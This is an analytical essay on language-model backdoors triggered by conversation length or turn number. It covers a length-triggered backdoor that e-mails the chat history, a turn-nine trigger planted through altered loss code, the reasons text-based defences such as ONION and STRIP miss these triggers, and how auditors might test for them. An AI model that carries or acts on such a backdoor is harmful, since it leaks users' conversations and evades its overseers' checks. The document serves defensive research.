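A chatbot keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. Before each reply, the software writes out everything so far and the model processes it all again. Zhang and colleagues put this as a probability. The reply *a<sub>T</sub>* at turn *T* depends on the system prompt *s*, the history *H* of earlier messages and replies, and the user's latest message *u<sub>T</sub>*:

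$$
a_T \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s,\ H_{<T},\ u_T)
$$

In that attack, the conversation history matters because it may contain the word "dormant". But every exchange also makes the input longer and adds a turn, whatever the conversation is about. A user can therefore activate a length or turn trigger by continuing to chat, without anyone typing a special word or phrase.

### How a conversation reaches a length threshold

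Write |*x*| for the number of tokens in a message, including its tags from the chat template. The input at turn *t* then has the length

$$
L_t=|s|+\sum_{i=1}^{t}|u_i|+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}|a_i|
$$

Suppose the system prompt has 100 tokens, each user message 25 and each reply 75. The input has 625 tokens at the sixth turn and 725 at the seventh, so the seventh turn is the first to pass a threshold of 700 tokens. If the replies are 300 tokens long instead, the input passes 700 at the third turn. In both cases the model's replies make up most of the added text, so longer replies bring the input to the threshold in fewer turns.

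The input grows in jumps. In the first example, it goes from 625 tokens to 725 and never has exactly 700. If the jumps vary in size but average 100 tokens, a long conversation has only about a 1% chance of landing on any particular length. It can also skip a band of lengths narrower than the jumps, but it will pass any threshold if it grows long enough.

### An e-mail that nobody asked for

Wen and colleagues tested this kind of self-activation, which they call a "time bomb", on a model that can use tools. Such a model requests an action by writing structured text, which other software reads and may act on. The backdoor's payload was a call to an e-mail tool, with the conversation so far as the body of the message. In the simulation, a user who did not know about the backdoor held ordinary conversations with the model.

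| Length of conversation | Trials | Tool call appeared | History leaked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

These percentages correspond to 1, 17 and 24 leaks. With so few long conversations, the true rate above 700 tokens could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 87%. The rise from 1% is still far too large to be chance, and a clean model would almost never e-mail a conversation unprompted.

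Wen and colleagues used a lenient test for a correct leak, comparing only the first 30 tokens of the e-mail's body with the real history. That is about 4% of a 700-token conversation. The results therefore show that the model starts copying the conversation, but not that it would copy all of it without errors.

The 37% in the middle row could come from either a blurred trigger boundary or a sharp one. A sharp threshold at about 605 tokens would give the same rate if the conversations in that row were spread evenly between 500 and 700 tokens and the backdoor fired 78% of the time above the threshold. Smaller length ranges would distinguish the two, but 46 conversations are too few to divide much further.

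A blurred boundary doesn't easily explain the failures above 700 tokens either, unless the threshold is close to 700. The payload is a more likely reason, because this model has to interrupt its normal behaviour, write a valid tool call and copy text into it, while a news classifier only has to produce one label. Wen and colleagues say the result depends on the model, how the software picks each token, the format of tool calls and the conversations. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and do not assume that software carries out every tool call a model writes.

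A real conversation may give the backdoor several chances. If each reply above 700 tokens has a 75% probability of leaking the history, independently of the others, two replies raise the chance of a leak to about 94%. If the backdoor instead fails because it works poorly with the conversation's subject, more replies may not help the attacker. More replies also increase the risk of exposure. If each reply below 500 tokens has a 1% chance of triggering a premature e-mail, five such replies would trigger at least one in about one conversation in twenty.

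Seven hundred tokens is about 500 English words, which two or three detailed answers can fill. An attacker would need a much higher threshold to keep the backdoor hidden during a few minutes of casual testing, and this experiment gives no evidence about thresholds that high.

### How the chat template reveals the turn

With a turn trigger, an attacker doesn't have to guess how much people will write. Lu and colleagues point out that a chat model does not receive the turn number directly. However, the chat template's role tags reveal it. At the ninth turn, the input contains nine tagged user messages and eight tagged replies.

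Attention could turn these tags into a signal. Suppose a head gives the same high score to the start token and to every user tag, and negligible scores to everything else. After *k* user messages, softmax gives the start token a weight of

$$
\frac{1}{k+1}
$$

The weight is 0.111 at the eighth turn and 0.100 at the ninth, a relative drop of 10%. If the user adds 500 tokens to the ninth message, the weight stays at 0.100, because the message still has one tag. If a head counted all tokens in the same way, its signal would change by only 0.05% between inputs of 2,000 and 2,001 tokens. The turn number is therefore easier to read precisely than the length, mainly because it is smaller. This is only one possible mechanism, since Lu and colleagues measured the models' replies and not what individual heads do.

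### Planting the rule through the training code

During fine-tuning, a routine compares the model's output with the reply stored in the training data and computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Lu and colleagues assume that an attacker has altered this routine. The routine already handles the training conversations, stored replies and model outputs, and it has access to the template format, so it can determine which turn each reply belongs to. It uses the stored reply as the correct answer for the first eight turns and the payload from the ninth turn onward. The rest of the training program then adjusts the weights as usual.

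The substitution happens only in memory, so the conversations on disk stay clean. The attacker does not change the original weights or the model's architecture, and has no access to the finished chatbot. Lu and colleagues credit the method, which is older than the turn trigger, to *Blind Backdoors*, a 2021 attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. They say later work on it dealt mainly with classifiers and models that learn a series of tasks.

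The altered loss has four terms. The poison term penalizes the model for failing to give the payload at a target turn, and the clean term penalizes it for failing to give the stored reply at any other turn. On their own, these two terms would have much the same effect as ordinary data poisoning that writes the payload into the later replies of the training conversations. A data provider could therefore plant a turn trigger too, but the owner could find the altered replies by reading the data.

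The third term is the penalty for favouring the payload at the wrong turn, without which Qwen's Clean Rate fell to 97.44%. Even a small error rate matters, because every early turn is another opportunity for the backdoor to reveal itself. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at each of the first eight turns, the chance of at least one early activation is

$$
1-0.9744^{8}\approx 19\%
$$

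compared with less than 0.1% for the full attack. One long conversation in five would then expose the backdoor before its target turn.

The fourth term encourages the model to spread its hidden states over many dimensions instead of a few. This is meant to help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning or pruning (removing some of the model's weights).

### Results from the ninth turn onward

Lu and colleagues planted the backdoor in four open models. The payload was a fixed message that the model was meant to give at every turn from the ninth onward.

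| Model | Success rate at target turns | Clean Rate at other turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.04% | 99.89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.64% | 99.99% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.29% | 99.96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 99.43% | 99.99% |
| Average | 98.10% | 99.96% |

The test set had 100 conversations of each length from 2 to 15 turns. If Lu and colleagues scored every turn, there were 2,800 target turns and 9,100 others, and all the percentages for individual models fit these totals. The backdoor would then have fired early ten times in Llama, four times in Mistral and once in each of the other two models.

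The training data helps explain this precision. Most conversations in UltraChat, the collection Lu and colleagues used, are short, so they joined compatible ones to make longer ones. They trained on 200 conversations of each length. Every conversation of nine turns or more trains the model to answer normally at the eighth turn and give the payload at the ninth, with nearly the same history. The training set contains 1,400 such pairs of turns. Wen and colleagues had to add examples near the threshold to get a similar contrast for length.

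By the same arithmetic, the attack made the payload the target for about 5,600 of the 23,800 replies in the training set, or 24%. The result therefore does not show that a turn trigger would work with few poisoned examples, as the length trigger did with 90. An attacker who controls the loss routine has little reason to use fewer, because the payload never appears in the stored data.

Lu and colleagues report that the backdoored models kept 97.78% of the clean models' usefulness, an average of two quite different results. Scores on MMLU's exam questions rose slightly, to 100.89% of the clean level, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell to 94.67%. Qwen's MT-Bench score dropped from about 7.95 to 7.00 out of 10. An owner with a clean copy of the model could notice a loss of that size, but would see nothing wrong if they checked only the exam scores. MMLU asks single questions,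 so none of its answers comes near the ninth turn.

On conversations from other collections, the average success rate was 91.73%, a drop of about six points. A model that had learned only to count turns should do equally well on any collection, so the drop suggests that the models also learned something particular to the training conversations, perhaps the typical message length or the places where Lu and colleagues had joined two conversations. The models may instead have recognised the right turn but made small changes to the fixed message, which the test counted as failures because it required an exact match.

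### Shorter answers instead of a fixed message

A fixed message makes success easy to measure, but users would quickly complain about it. Lu and colleagues therefore also trained models to shorten their answers to one sentence after the eighth turn. These answers still address the question.

Suppose someone has been asking a chatbot about baking and, at the ninth turn, asks how to store a sourdough starter. A clean model might explain how cold to keep it, how often to feed it and how to tell when it has gone bad. The backdoored model replies only that it keeps well in the fridge with a weekly feeding. This answer is correct and relevant, so the user may attribute its brevity to the question or assume that chatbots get worse in long conversations.

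The owner can't find the degraded answers by searching the logs for a repeated phrase, because each answer is different. The damage may also be hard to see in the average rating. If one reply in ten comes after the eighth turn and the ratings of those replies fall by two points out of ten, the overall rating falls by only 0.2. To see the drop, the owner has to separate the ratings by turn.

In an earlier version of their experiment, Lu and colleagues trained models to give worse answers at every even-numbered turn. Scoring this payload requires a normal answer for comparison, so a second model, Qwen-14B, acted as judge and compared each answer with the original reply for helpfulness, correctness, completeness, specificity and coherence. In 89% to 95% of test conversations, depending on the model, the answers were worse at all the target turns. The judge also marked 0.19% to 4.21% of the other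 turns as degraded, whereas the same attack with an advertisement as its payload produced no false activations. Some of the turns marked as degraded may have been ordinary weak answers or mistakes by the judge. A model's owner investigating complaints would also have difficulty telling a backdoor from an ordinary bad answer.

### Separating turn from length

Ninth-turn inputs are usually longer than eighth-turn inputs, so the success rates alone cannot show that these models respond to the turn number. The models might have learned a length threshold that most conversations pass at about the ninth turn.

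Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length separately from turn number by giving the backdoored DeepSeek model groups of ninth-turn inputs with average lengths from 1,842 to 3,885 tokens. The backdoor activated on 96.9% to 98.6% of the inputs in every group, so doubling the length made almost no difference. Long inputs that stopped at the eighth turn did not activate it. If the trigger were a length threshold low enough to include the shorter ninth-turn inputs, any longer eighth-turn input would also have activated the backdoor.

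This is good evidence that the turn matters more than the length, but it comes from one model, which also had the highest success rate of the four. Llama's lower success rate and more frequent early activations could mean that it relies partly on length. The test also doesn't show whether the model counts user tags, assistant tags or separators, because all of these increase together.

Lu and colleagues first published the attack in January 2026, with experiments they have since replaced. That version reported an average success rate of 99.52%, and 99.19% on other datasets. Its attacker distributed a poisoned model instead of altering someone else's training code. The latest version reports lower figures, but these do not show that the attack became weaker, because the task also changed. In the first version, the trigger was every even-numbered turn and the payload was an advertisement. A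 conversation counted as a success only if the advertisement appeared in every target turn, whereas the newer success rate counts each turn separately.

A trigger on even-numbered turns helps test whether a model relies on length alone. A conversation's input only gets longer, so a model that follows a length threshold would keep firing once it started. All four models in the older experiments learned to fire at the second turn, stop at the third and fire again at the fourth, with no false activations on odd-numbered turns. Llama also learned to fire at every third turn, with a success rate of 99.69%, and at every fourth, with 100%. These models could therefore detect something other than total length. The newer models may not use the same signal, because a length threshold could partly reproduce their single change at the ninth turn.

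### Two ways to reach an unsuspecting user

Both attacks can reach a user who knows nothing about them, but they require different access and rely on different signals.

| | Accumulated length (Wen and colleagues) | Turn number (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Some of the training examples | The code that computes the loss |
| Signal | Total tokens, including the system prompt and the model's replies | Number of turns, as marked by the chat template |
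| When a conversation meets the condition | Earlier if messages are long, later if they are short | At the same turn in every conversation |
| Payload | A tool call that copies the conversation | A fixed message or a shorter answer |
| Success once the condition is met | 75% of 32 conversations of 700 tokens or more | 98.10% of target turns, averaged over four models |
| Firing too early | 1% of trials below 500 tokens | 0.04% of turns before the ninth |

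The length and turn-number attacks in the last two rows differ in payload and training as well as trigger, so the gap between their success rates can't be attributed to the trigger alone. Copying a conversation into a tool call is harder than repeating a fixed message, and only the turn attack had a penalty against early firing. Length triggers also succeeded at least 96% of the time when the payload was a news label. A fair comparison would plant both triggers in the same model, with the same payload and training method.

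Length and turn triggers differ more clearly in how much the attacker has to guess about later use. For a length trigger, the attacker has to estimate the length of a system prompt that may not exist yet and how much users and the model will write. A conversation with short messages might end before it reaches the threshold, while a single pasted document could exceed it at the first turn. For a turn trigger, the attacker has to estimate only how many turns conversations last and how many turns the owner's tests cover.

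Lu and colleagues argue that this favours the attacker, because testing long conversations takes many replies. A tester limited to 900 replies could try 900 different opening questions, or hold 100 conversations of nine turns each. The longer conversations would cover far fewer subjects and still miss a backdoor that activates on the tenth turn.

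## Why defences that inspect text miss these triggers

Most defences against backdoors in language models treat the trigger as a piece of text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a backdoored model as one that switches to its payload when the trigger *T* occurs somewhere in the input *x* (*T* ∈ *x*). A trigger based on length or dialogue turn has no such text to find, delete or reword, so a defence built on this definition can only stop the backdoor by accident or detect it through its payload.

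Few tests have been published. Wen and colleagues tried three defences on length triggers. Lu and colleagues tried two text-based defences on turn triggers, along with changes to the model and the chat template. Both teams were testing their own attacks. For other defences, we have to infer the results from how they work.

### Deleting words that look out of place

ONION assumes that a trigger word is improbable in its context. It removes each word from the text in turn and uses a language model to measure the perplexity (PPL) of what remains. If *x*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the text without word *i*, ONION deletes the word when

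$$
\text{PPL}(x)-\text{PPL}(x_{-i})>\delta
$$

where δ is a cut-off that the defender chooses. A football report that starts with "cf" becomes much more predictable without "cf", so ONION deletes it and the model sees an ordinary report.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION against four text-level triggers in BERT classifiers. The table compares its results on news topics with those for length and turn triggers. The length figure is for the harshest of three cut-offs, and the turn figure is an average over four chat models.

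| Trigger | Success rate without ONION | Success rate with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.55% | 6.75% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 81.62% |
| Biblical style | 99.83% | 92.76% |
| Grammatical pattern | 93.55% | 96.52% |
| Input length | 100% | 90.5% |
| Turn number | 98.10% | 98.20% |

ONION works well only against rare-word triggers. It misses triggers that consist of a sentence of common words or a writing style, as well as non-content triggers. A better detector of odd writing could in principle recognise a news story written in a biblical style, but no such improvement would help with a length trigger, because the text isn't odd.

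ONION slightly lowers the length trigger's success rate because its deletions shorten the input. At the three cut-offs, the average input fell from 100 tokens to 98.4, 95.8 and 89.9, and the success rate fell to 98.9%, 95.8% and 90.5%. Wen and colleagues conclude that some inputs near the threshold became too short to activate the backdoor. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 95 inputs, which would mean that the harshest setting prevented the payload on nine of them.

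That is fewer than one might expect if the threshold was 90 tokens, as in the other two defence tests, because an average of 89.9 should put roughly half the inputs below it. The blurred boundary of length triggers may explain this, or a few inputs may have lost many tokens while the rest stayed above 90.

A defender who deletes more words risks doing more damage to clean inputs. ONION already lowered accuracy on them by about two percentage points on average in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

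An exact-length trigger should be more fragile, though Wen and colleagues report no test of ONION against this kind of trigger. Even ONION's mildest setting removed 1.6 tokens on average, enough to move many inputs off a single target length. Deletions could also shorten a harmless 92-token story to exactly 90 tokens and activate the backdoor.

Deleting words does not affect a turn trigger, because a ninth message with two words missing is still the ninth message and the chat template gives it the same tags. With ONION in place, attack success rates in Lu and colleagues' four models ranged from 95.47% to 99.82%, and none differed by more than 1.2 points from the rate without ONION.

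### Rewriting the wording

Back-translation translates a message into another language and back, which should preserve the meaning but often removes an inserted word or an unusual construction. It did no better than ONION against the turn trigger. The attack's success rate was between 94.83% and 99.61%, and the average of 98.14% was almost exactly the rate without any defence.

Nobody appears to have published a test of back-translation on a length trigger. Rewriting usually changes the number of tokens, so it should stop some texts from activating the backdoor and cause others to activate it. For example, if the threshold is 90 tokens and rewriting shortens a text by a tenth, a 95-token story falls to about 86 tokens and no longer activates the backdoor, but a 130-token story falls to 117 and still does. If rewriting instead lengthens a text by a tenth, a harmless 85-token story grows to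 about 94 tokens and activates it.

The effect of rewriting inputs on an exact-length trigger depends on who activates it. An accomplice who trims a message to exactly 90 tokens would usually fail, because the rewritten version would have a different length. Among ordinary users, if neighbouring lengths are equally common, rewriting would move about as many inputs onto the target length as off it, so the backdoor would fire about as often as before but for different people.

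Rewriting has less effect in a long conversation because the defence changes only the user's messages. In the earlier example of a growing conversation, the input at the seventh turn has 725 tokens, of which the user wrote 175. Shortening the user's messages by a tenth removes about 18 tokens, so the input stays above a threshold of 700.

### Mixing the input with other texts

STRIP tests whether the model's answer stays the same when the input changes. It makes several copies of the input, mixes each with a different clean text, and compares the model's answers. If the input is a football report and the added texts cover business, politics and science, a clean news classifier gives different answers for different copies. If the report contains the trigger word "cf", so does every copy, and the backdoored model labels every copy "World".

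The measure of variation is entropy. With *p<sub>j</sub>* as the probability of answer *j*,

$$
H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j
$$

Entropy is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. STRIP treats an input with suspiciously low entropy as triggered.

Wen and colleagues applied STRIP to a clean version of Gemma-3-4B and a backdoored version with a threshold of 90 tokens. They used 50 inputs in each length range and 15 mixed copies of each input. Each added text contributed about 60 tokens.

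| Length of input | Approximate length after mixing | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

A 65-token input grows to about 125 tokens, well past the threshold, so the backdoored model answers World on nearly every copy and the entropy falls to 0.01. An input of 25 to 30 tokens grows to 85 to 90 tokens and stays at or below the threshold. Most inputs in the first row are in that range, and the backdoored model's answers to them vary as much as the clean model's.

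The copies in the second row should have at least 95 tokens, yet the entropy falls only to 0.79. The added texts average 60 tokens, but some are shorter, and a 40-token input mixed with a 40-token text has only 80. The entropy therefore probably declines gradually down the table because the added texts vary in length. The clean model's entropy also falls, presumably because the original story makes up more of the mixture and has more influence on the answer.

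None of the inputs in this test was long enough to activate the backdoor by itself, so STRIP would flag a harmless 65-token story as triggered. A defender with a clean model for comparison could tell from the low entropy that something is wrong with the backdoored model, but not which inputs activate it. If a company set its cut-off by running the suspect model on ordinary 65-token stories, all of them would have low entropy, so none would stand out.

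The result also depends on the type of length trigger. If the backdoor fires only at exactly 90 tokens, a triggering input has 90 tokens and its mixed copies have about 150. The copies are too long to fire the backdoor, so the model answers them as usual and the entropy looks normal. The same happens with a band from 90 to 110 tokens. Copies of shorter inputs could reach the target length by chance, but this would be rare. If the added texts had 40 equally common lengths, one of which brought the input to exactly 90 tokens, about two-thirds of 15-copy sets would contain no copy of that length. Wen and colleagues expect exact and band triggers to escape detection this way but give no measurements.

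A turn trigger might be easier for STRIP to detect, although Lu and colleagues did not try it. STRIP mixes other texts into the user's latest message, which adds words but not turns. At the ninth turn, every mixed copy would still meet the condition, so a backdoor that outputs a fixed message would give it in reply to all of them, as with a word trigger. The defender would have to run the test during long conversations and compare whole replies, because many normal replies start with the same word. The shortened answers that Lu and colleagues also tested would probably escape detection, since each one depends on what the message asks.

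### Searching for an unusually favoured output

BAIT looks for the payload, not the trigger. In a fixed payload, each token makes the next one very likely, so a scanner can start from a possible first token, extend it, and check whether one particular continuation is very likely. A second language model then judges whether the resulting text looks suspicious.

BAIT flagged none of the backdoored models with a 90-token threshold when Wen and colleagues tested it, although it seems well suited to a trigger that leaves no trace in the text. Its search either ended without a meaningful result or returned a string unrelated to the payload. It did not flag the clean models either.

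The length trigger may not be why BAIT missed these backdoors. If the models were the news classifiers, the payload was the label World, which is so short that it gives BAIT almost no chain of tokens to follow. World is also often the correct answer, so it wouldn't look suspicious. A better test would use a long fixed sentence as the payload in two backdoors, one with a word trigger and one with a length trigger.

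BAIT also misses some ordinary backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on models with a word trigger and a fixed payload. Its detection rate was 92% for one family of models, 77% for another and 43% for a third. It did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. They found that BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the real payload, similar to what happened with the length-triggered models.

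### Reconstructing the trigger phrase

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger, based on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. In the main test, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code.

Each of those backdoors had a fixed phrase as its trigger. No published test covers length or turn triggers, so the following is an inference from the scanner's four steps.

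The first step makes the model leak training data. The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message and lets it write the rest, using 510 settings for choosing the next token. This step does not need a trigger phrase, so a model with a length backdoor could write out a poisoned story along with its false label. It might even activate its own backdoor if the message it writes exceeds the length threshold before the reply begins.

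The second step searches the leaked texts for recurring strings. A trigger phrase recurs because every poisoned example contains it, but the stories in a length attack share no phrase. A fixed payload could still recur, as could the fixed opening of a reply that leaks the system prompt.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of some simple questions, and scores its effect. One part of the score concerns attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger phrase attend mainly to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. For *X* candidate tokens at the start of an input of *N* tokens, the scanner computes

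$$
\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}
$$

where *Ā<sub>ij</sub>* is the average attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. A low value suggests a trigger. This measure has no counterpart for length, because with no trigger tokens *X* is 0 and the formula is undefined.

The other two parts of the score measure how predictable the output becomes and how far it departs from the model's normal reply. Both could apply to a length trigger if the scanner compared short inputs with long ones. But as designed, the scanner adds at most ten tokens to a short question and never starts a second turn, so it would probably not reach a threshold of 90 tokens and certainly would not reach a ninth turn.

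The fourth step compares the model's replies with and without the best candidate triggers. The replies would be much the same, so the scanner would report that the model is clean. A person who read the leaked texts from the first step might still notice a repeated advertisement or an unexplained call to an e-mail tool.

How much would leak is uncertain. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised data in a model triggered by a meaning rather than a set phrase, and found only weak evidence of it. The inputs in a length attack vary at least as much as the inputs that triggered that model. In Lu and colleagues' attack, the model was trained to give the payload in about a quarter of replies, which should favour memorisation. But to leak it, the model would first have to write eight normal exchanges, and the altered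 loss made the payload less likely until then.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed the scanner, say they focused mainly on fixed triggers and did not study variable or context-dependent ones. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed text, and may miss other types of backdoor.

Khilar's method measures, without running the suspect model, how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary, and compares this with several clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. A length trigger has no such token, but the ranking still puts some token first, so an auditor might spend time on a word unrelated to the backdoor. Turn triggers are less clear, because the model recognises turns partly by role tags, which are tokens. These tags might rank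 unusually high, but the method discards punctuation and short fragments, which could remove some of them.

Ranking words by their effect on the output has a similar problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, describe a search for a word that turns negative reviews positive. Words such as "fabulous" dominated the list, while the real trigger, "seriously", ranked 830th. After a correction for words naturally associated with the target label, it ranked second. In a search of a length-triggered news classifier, words from world news would presumably come first, and after the correction there would be no trigger word left to rise. (In Li and colleagues' own attack, a word makes the model's *reply* much longer. Length there is the payload, not the trigger.)

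Zhang and colleagues' own defence, BadLLM-TG, searches more broadly. A large language model rewrites texts and receives feedback on how strongly the suspect classifier then favours the attacker's label. The search starts from patterns in the poisoned training data, so the defender needs that data. The rewriter can change a text in any way, including making it longer. If it expanded a football report past 90 tokens, the classifier would answer World and the search would favour similar rewrites. The method could therefore find a length trigger by accident, though the rewriter might describe the trigger as added background detail instead of length. Zhang and colleagues tested BadLLM-TG only on text-level triggers.

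*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* works backwards from a known payload to the trigger. The method finds a change to the model's hidden states that produces the payload, then compares that change with internal features whose meaning researchers have identified. It worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and it covered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the year. In principle, a length trigger could show up as a feature for token count if the set of known features included one, but the defender would still have to know the payload in advance.

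### Watching the model instead of the text

Wen and colleagues say that current defences fail because nobody designed them to look for length triggers. They do not claim that such triggers are undetectable. A defender who knows that length can matter can vary it deliberately, and some methods might catch the payload without any knowledge of the trigger.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's confidence as it writes. Several next words are often plausible in normal text, but the model predicts each word of a memorised payload with near certainty because training repeated it so often. With 10,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and three passes through the data, the model trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. ConfGuard stops the reply after ten consecutive tokens, each with a probability above 99%.

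It caught nearly all payloads activated by rare words, grammar or style, with few false alarms in most settings. Because the rule ignores the input, it should also work when the trigger is a length or a turn, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. The payload would matter more than the trigger:

| Payload | Would ConfGuard be likely to notice it? |
|---|---|
| News label | No, because it is too short |
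| Lu and colleagues' fixed message | Perhaps not, because its five words probably make fewer than ten tokens |
| Leaked system prompt | Probably, because copying is highly predictable, but honest quotation might also set it off |
| Answer shortened to one sentence | No, because the wording is new each time |

A shorter window would catch the fixed message but would also stop more normal replies.

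A defender with access to the model's hidden states can instead try to detect the moment when a backdoor activates, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats as a different problem from finding the trigger. The paper cites probes that recognised imminent misbehaviour in deliberately backdoored models with an AUC above 0.99, even when the probes' training examples did not contain the trigger. Such a probe might also work for a length trigger, if the model's state before the payload is similar whatever activated it. The paper warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

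Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. They take a clean model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a second set of prompts and look for prompts where the hidden states still differ. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the first set of prompts almost never contains the trigger.

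The differences also appear on prompts related in meaning to the trigger, which helps an auditor guess it. One of their models produced a villain's quotation when users expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 at placing related prompts near the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order scores 0.18.

Length triggers would disrupt both parts of this method. Ordinary prompts vary in length, so the first set would contain many that exceed a low threshold, and the clean model would learn to imitate the backdoor. If every prompt in both sets fell below the threshold, the backdoor would never activate and the two models' outputs would match. The method could work only if the first set contained short prompts and the second contained long ones. Even then, the prompts with the largest differences would have no subject in common, and the auditor would have to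 sort them by length to see the pattern. Long prompts might also produce large differences because the clean model had been trained only on short ones. To rule that out, the auditor would have to repeat the procedure with a model known to be clean in place of the suspect model.

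## Testing a model for length, position and turn triggers

Wen and colleagues outline a test for length triggers that involves giving the model similar inputs of controlled lengths and checking for abrupt changes in behaviour. They do not report trying it as an audit, so its design and limits must be worked out from arithmetic and research on how ordinary models handle long inputs.

### One request at many lengths

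An auditor checking a shop's chatbot for a length trigger can take a question with a known answer, such as how long customers have to return a product, pad the input with unrelated text to 200 tokens, then 300 and so on, and compare the replies. The auditor keeps the wording of the question, the system prompt, the number of messages and the available tools the same. They also have to control how the software picks each token. Always picking the most probable one removes random variation, but it can hide a payload that the model would produce only 15% of the time. Sampling many replies is better near a suspected trigger length.

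The test must also give the payload a chance to appear. A model can leak a system prompt only if it has one, and it probably won't call an e-mail tool unless the test provides one, though a simulated tool is enough. Test stories for a news classifier should cover all the topics, because a backdoor that makes the classifier answer "World" can't be detected on world news, where that answer is correct.

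The auditor should measure the whole formatted input with the model's own tokenizer. If the system prompt has 500 tokens and the auditor counts only the user's message, a sweep from 10 to 400 tokens covers total lengths above 510 and misses any trigger that fires only at shorter lengths. Chat software may also cut or summarise old messages before the model reads them, so an input of 10,000 tokens can arrive as 4,000. The auditor therefore needs a record of the tokens that reach the model to know which lengths the audit covered.

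Masked padding did not set off Wen and colleagues' backdoor, so the added text has to be visible to the model, and visible text can itself change the model's behavior. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 tokens of one of four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, completed the most harmful tasks with fiction and the fewest with descriptions of other tasks. An auditor who used only one kind of padding could therefore mistake its effect for an effect of length. A length trigger should fire at the same token count with every kind.

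Hadeliya and colleagues also found that performance fell faster when the padding came after the task than before it. An auditor should try both placements at the same total length. This would also test for a trigger based on the request's position in the input, a kind that neither Wen and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues built.

### How many lengths the test has to cover

Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* advises companies to compare a model's behaviour at different input lengths, for example 500 and 5,000 tokens. This would reveal a threshold between those lengths, but it would miss a threshold of 6,000 tokens, which neither input reaches, and a backdoor active only between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. It could also miss the 90-token threshold in Wen and colleagues' Gemma model, because both inputs would trigger the payload. To detect that, the auditor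 also needs a very short input or a clean model for comparison.

Any test beyond the threshold can reveal a threshold trigger, and no test clearly short of it can. For a band that contains *w* different lengths, the auditor has to space the tests no more than *w* tokens apart. Covering every length up to *L*<sub>max</sub> then takes

$$
N=\left\lfloor \frac{L_{\max}}{w}\right\rfloor
$$

tests, where the brackets mean rounding down. The table assumes a maximum of 8,192 tokens and a payload that appears whenever the input meets the condition.

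| Trigger | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 at the maximum length, plus a comparison |
| Band of 100 lengths | 81 |
| Band of 21 lengths, such as 90 to 110 | 390 |
| Exact length | 8,192 |

Ordinary long-context benchmarks leave much wider gaps. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests models at about 2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, with 800 items in each test set. A backdoor that fires only between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens would not activate in these tests. Running 800 items at six lengths takes 4,800 inputs. Spacing those inputs evenly up to 128,000 tokens would cover every band at least 28 tokens wide, but with only one input at each length.

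Random lengths are inefficient for finding an exact-length trigger. If each of 1,000 prompts has a random length from 1 to 8,192, the chance that at least one hits the target is

$$
1-\left(1-\frac{1}{8192}\right)^{1000}\approx 11.5\%
$$

Reaching 95% would take about 24,500 prompts, three times as many as testing each length once.

The 8,192 inputs in a complete sweep contain 33.6 million tokens in total, but they can share most of the computation. Because of the causal mask, the software can process one long padding text once, then reuse the result up to each length and add the request there. With a 50-token request, that means processing about 0.4 million tokens. Inputs with the padding after the request can also share computation, as long as the request stays the same. The saving is lost if every length has new padding, and an auditor who can reach the model only through a commercial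 service may not be able to control this reuse.

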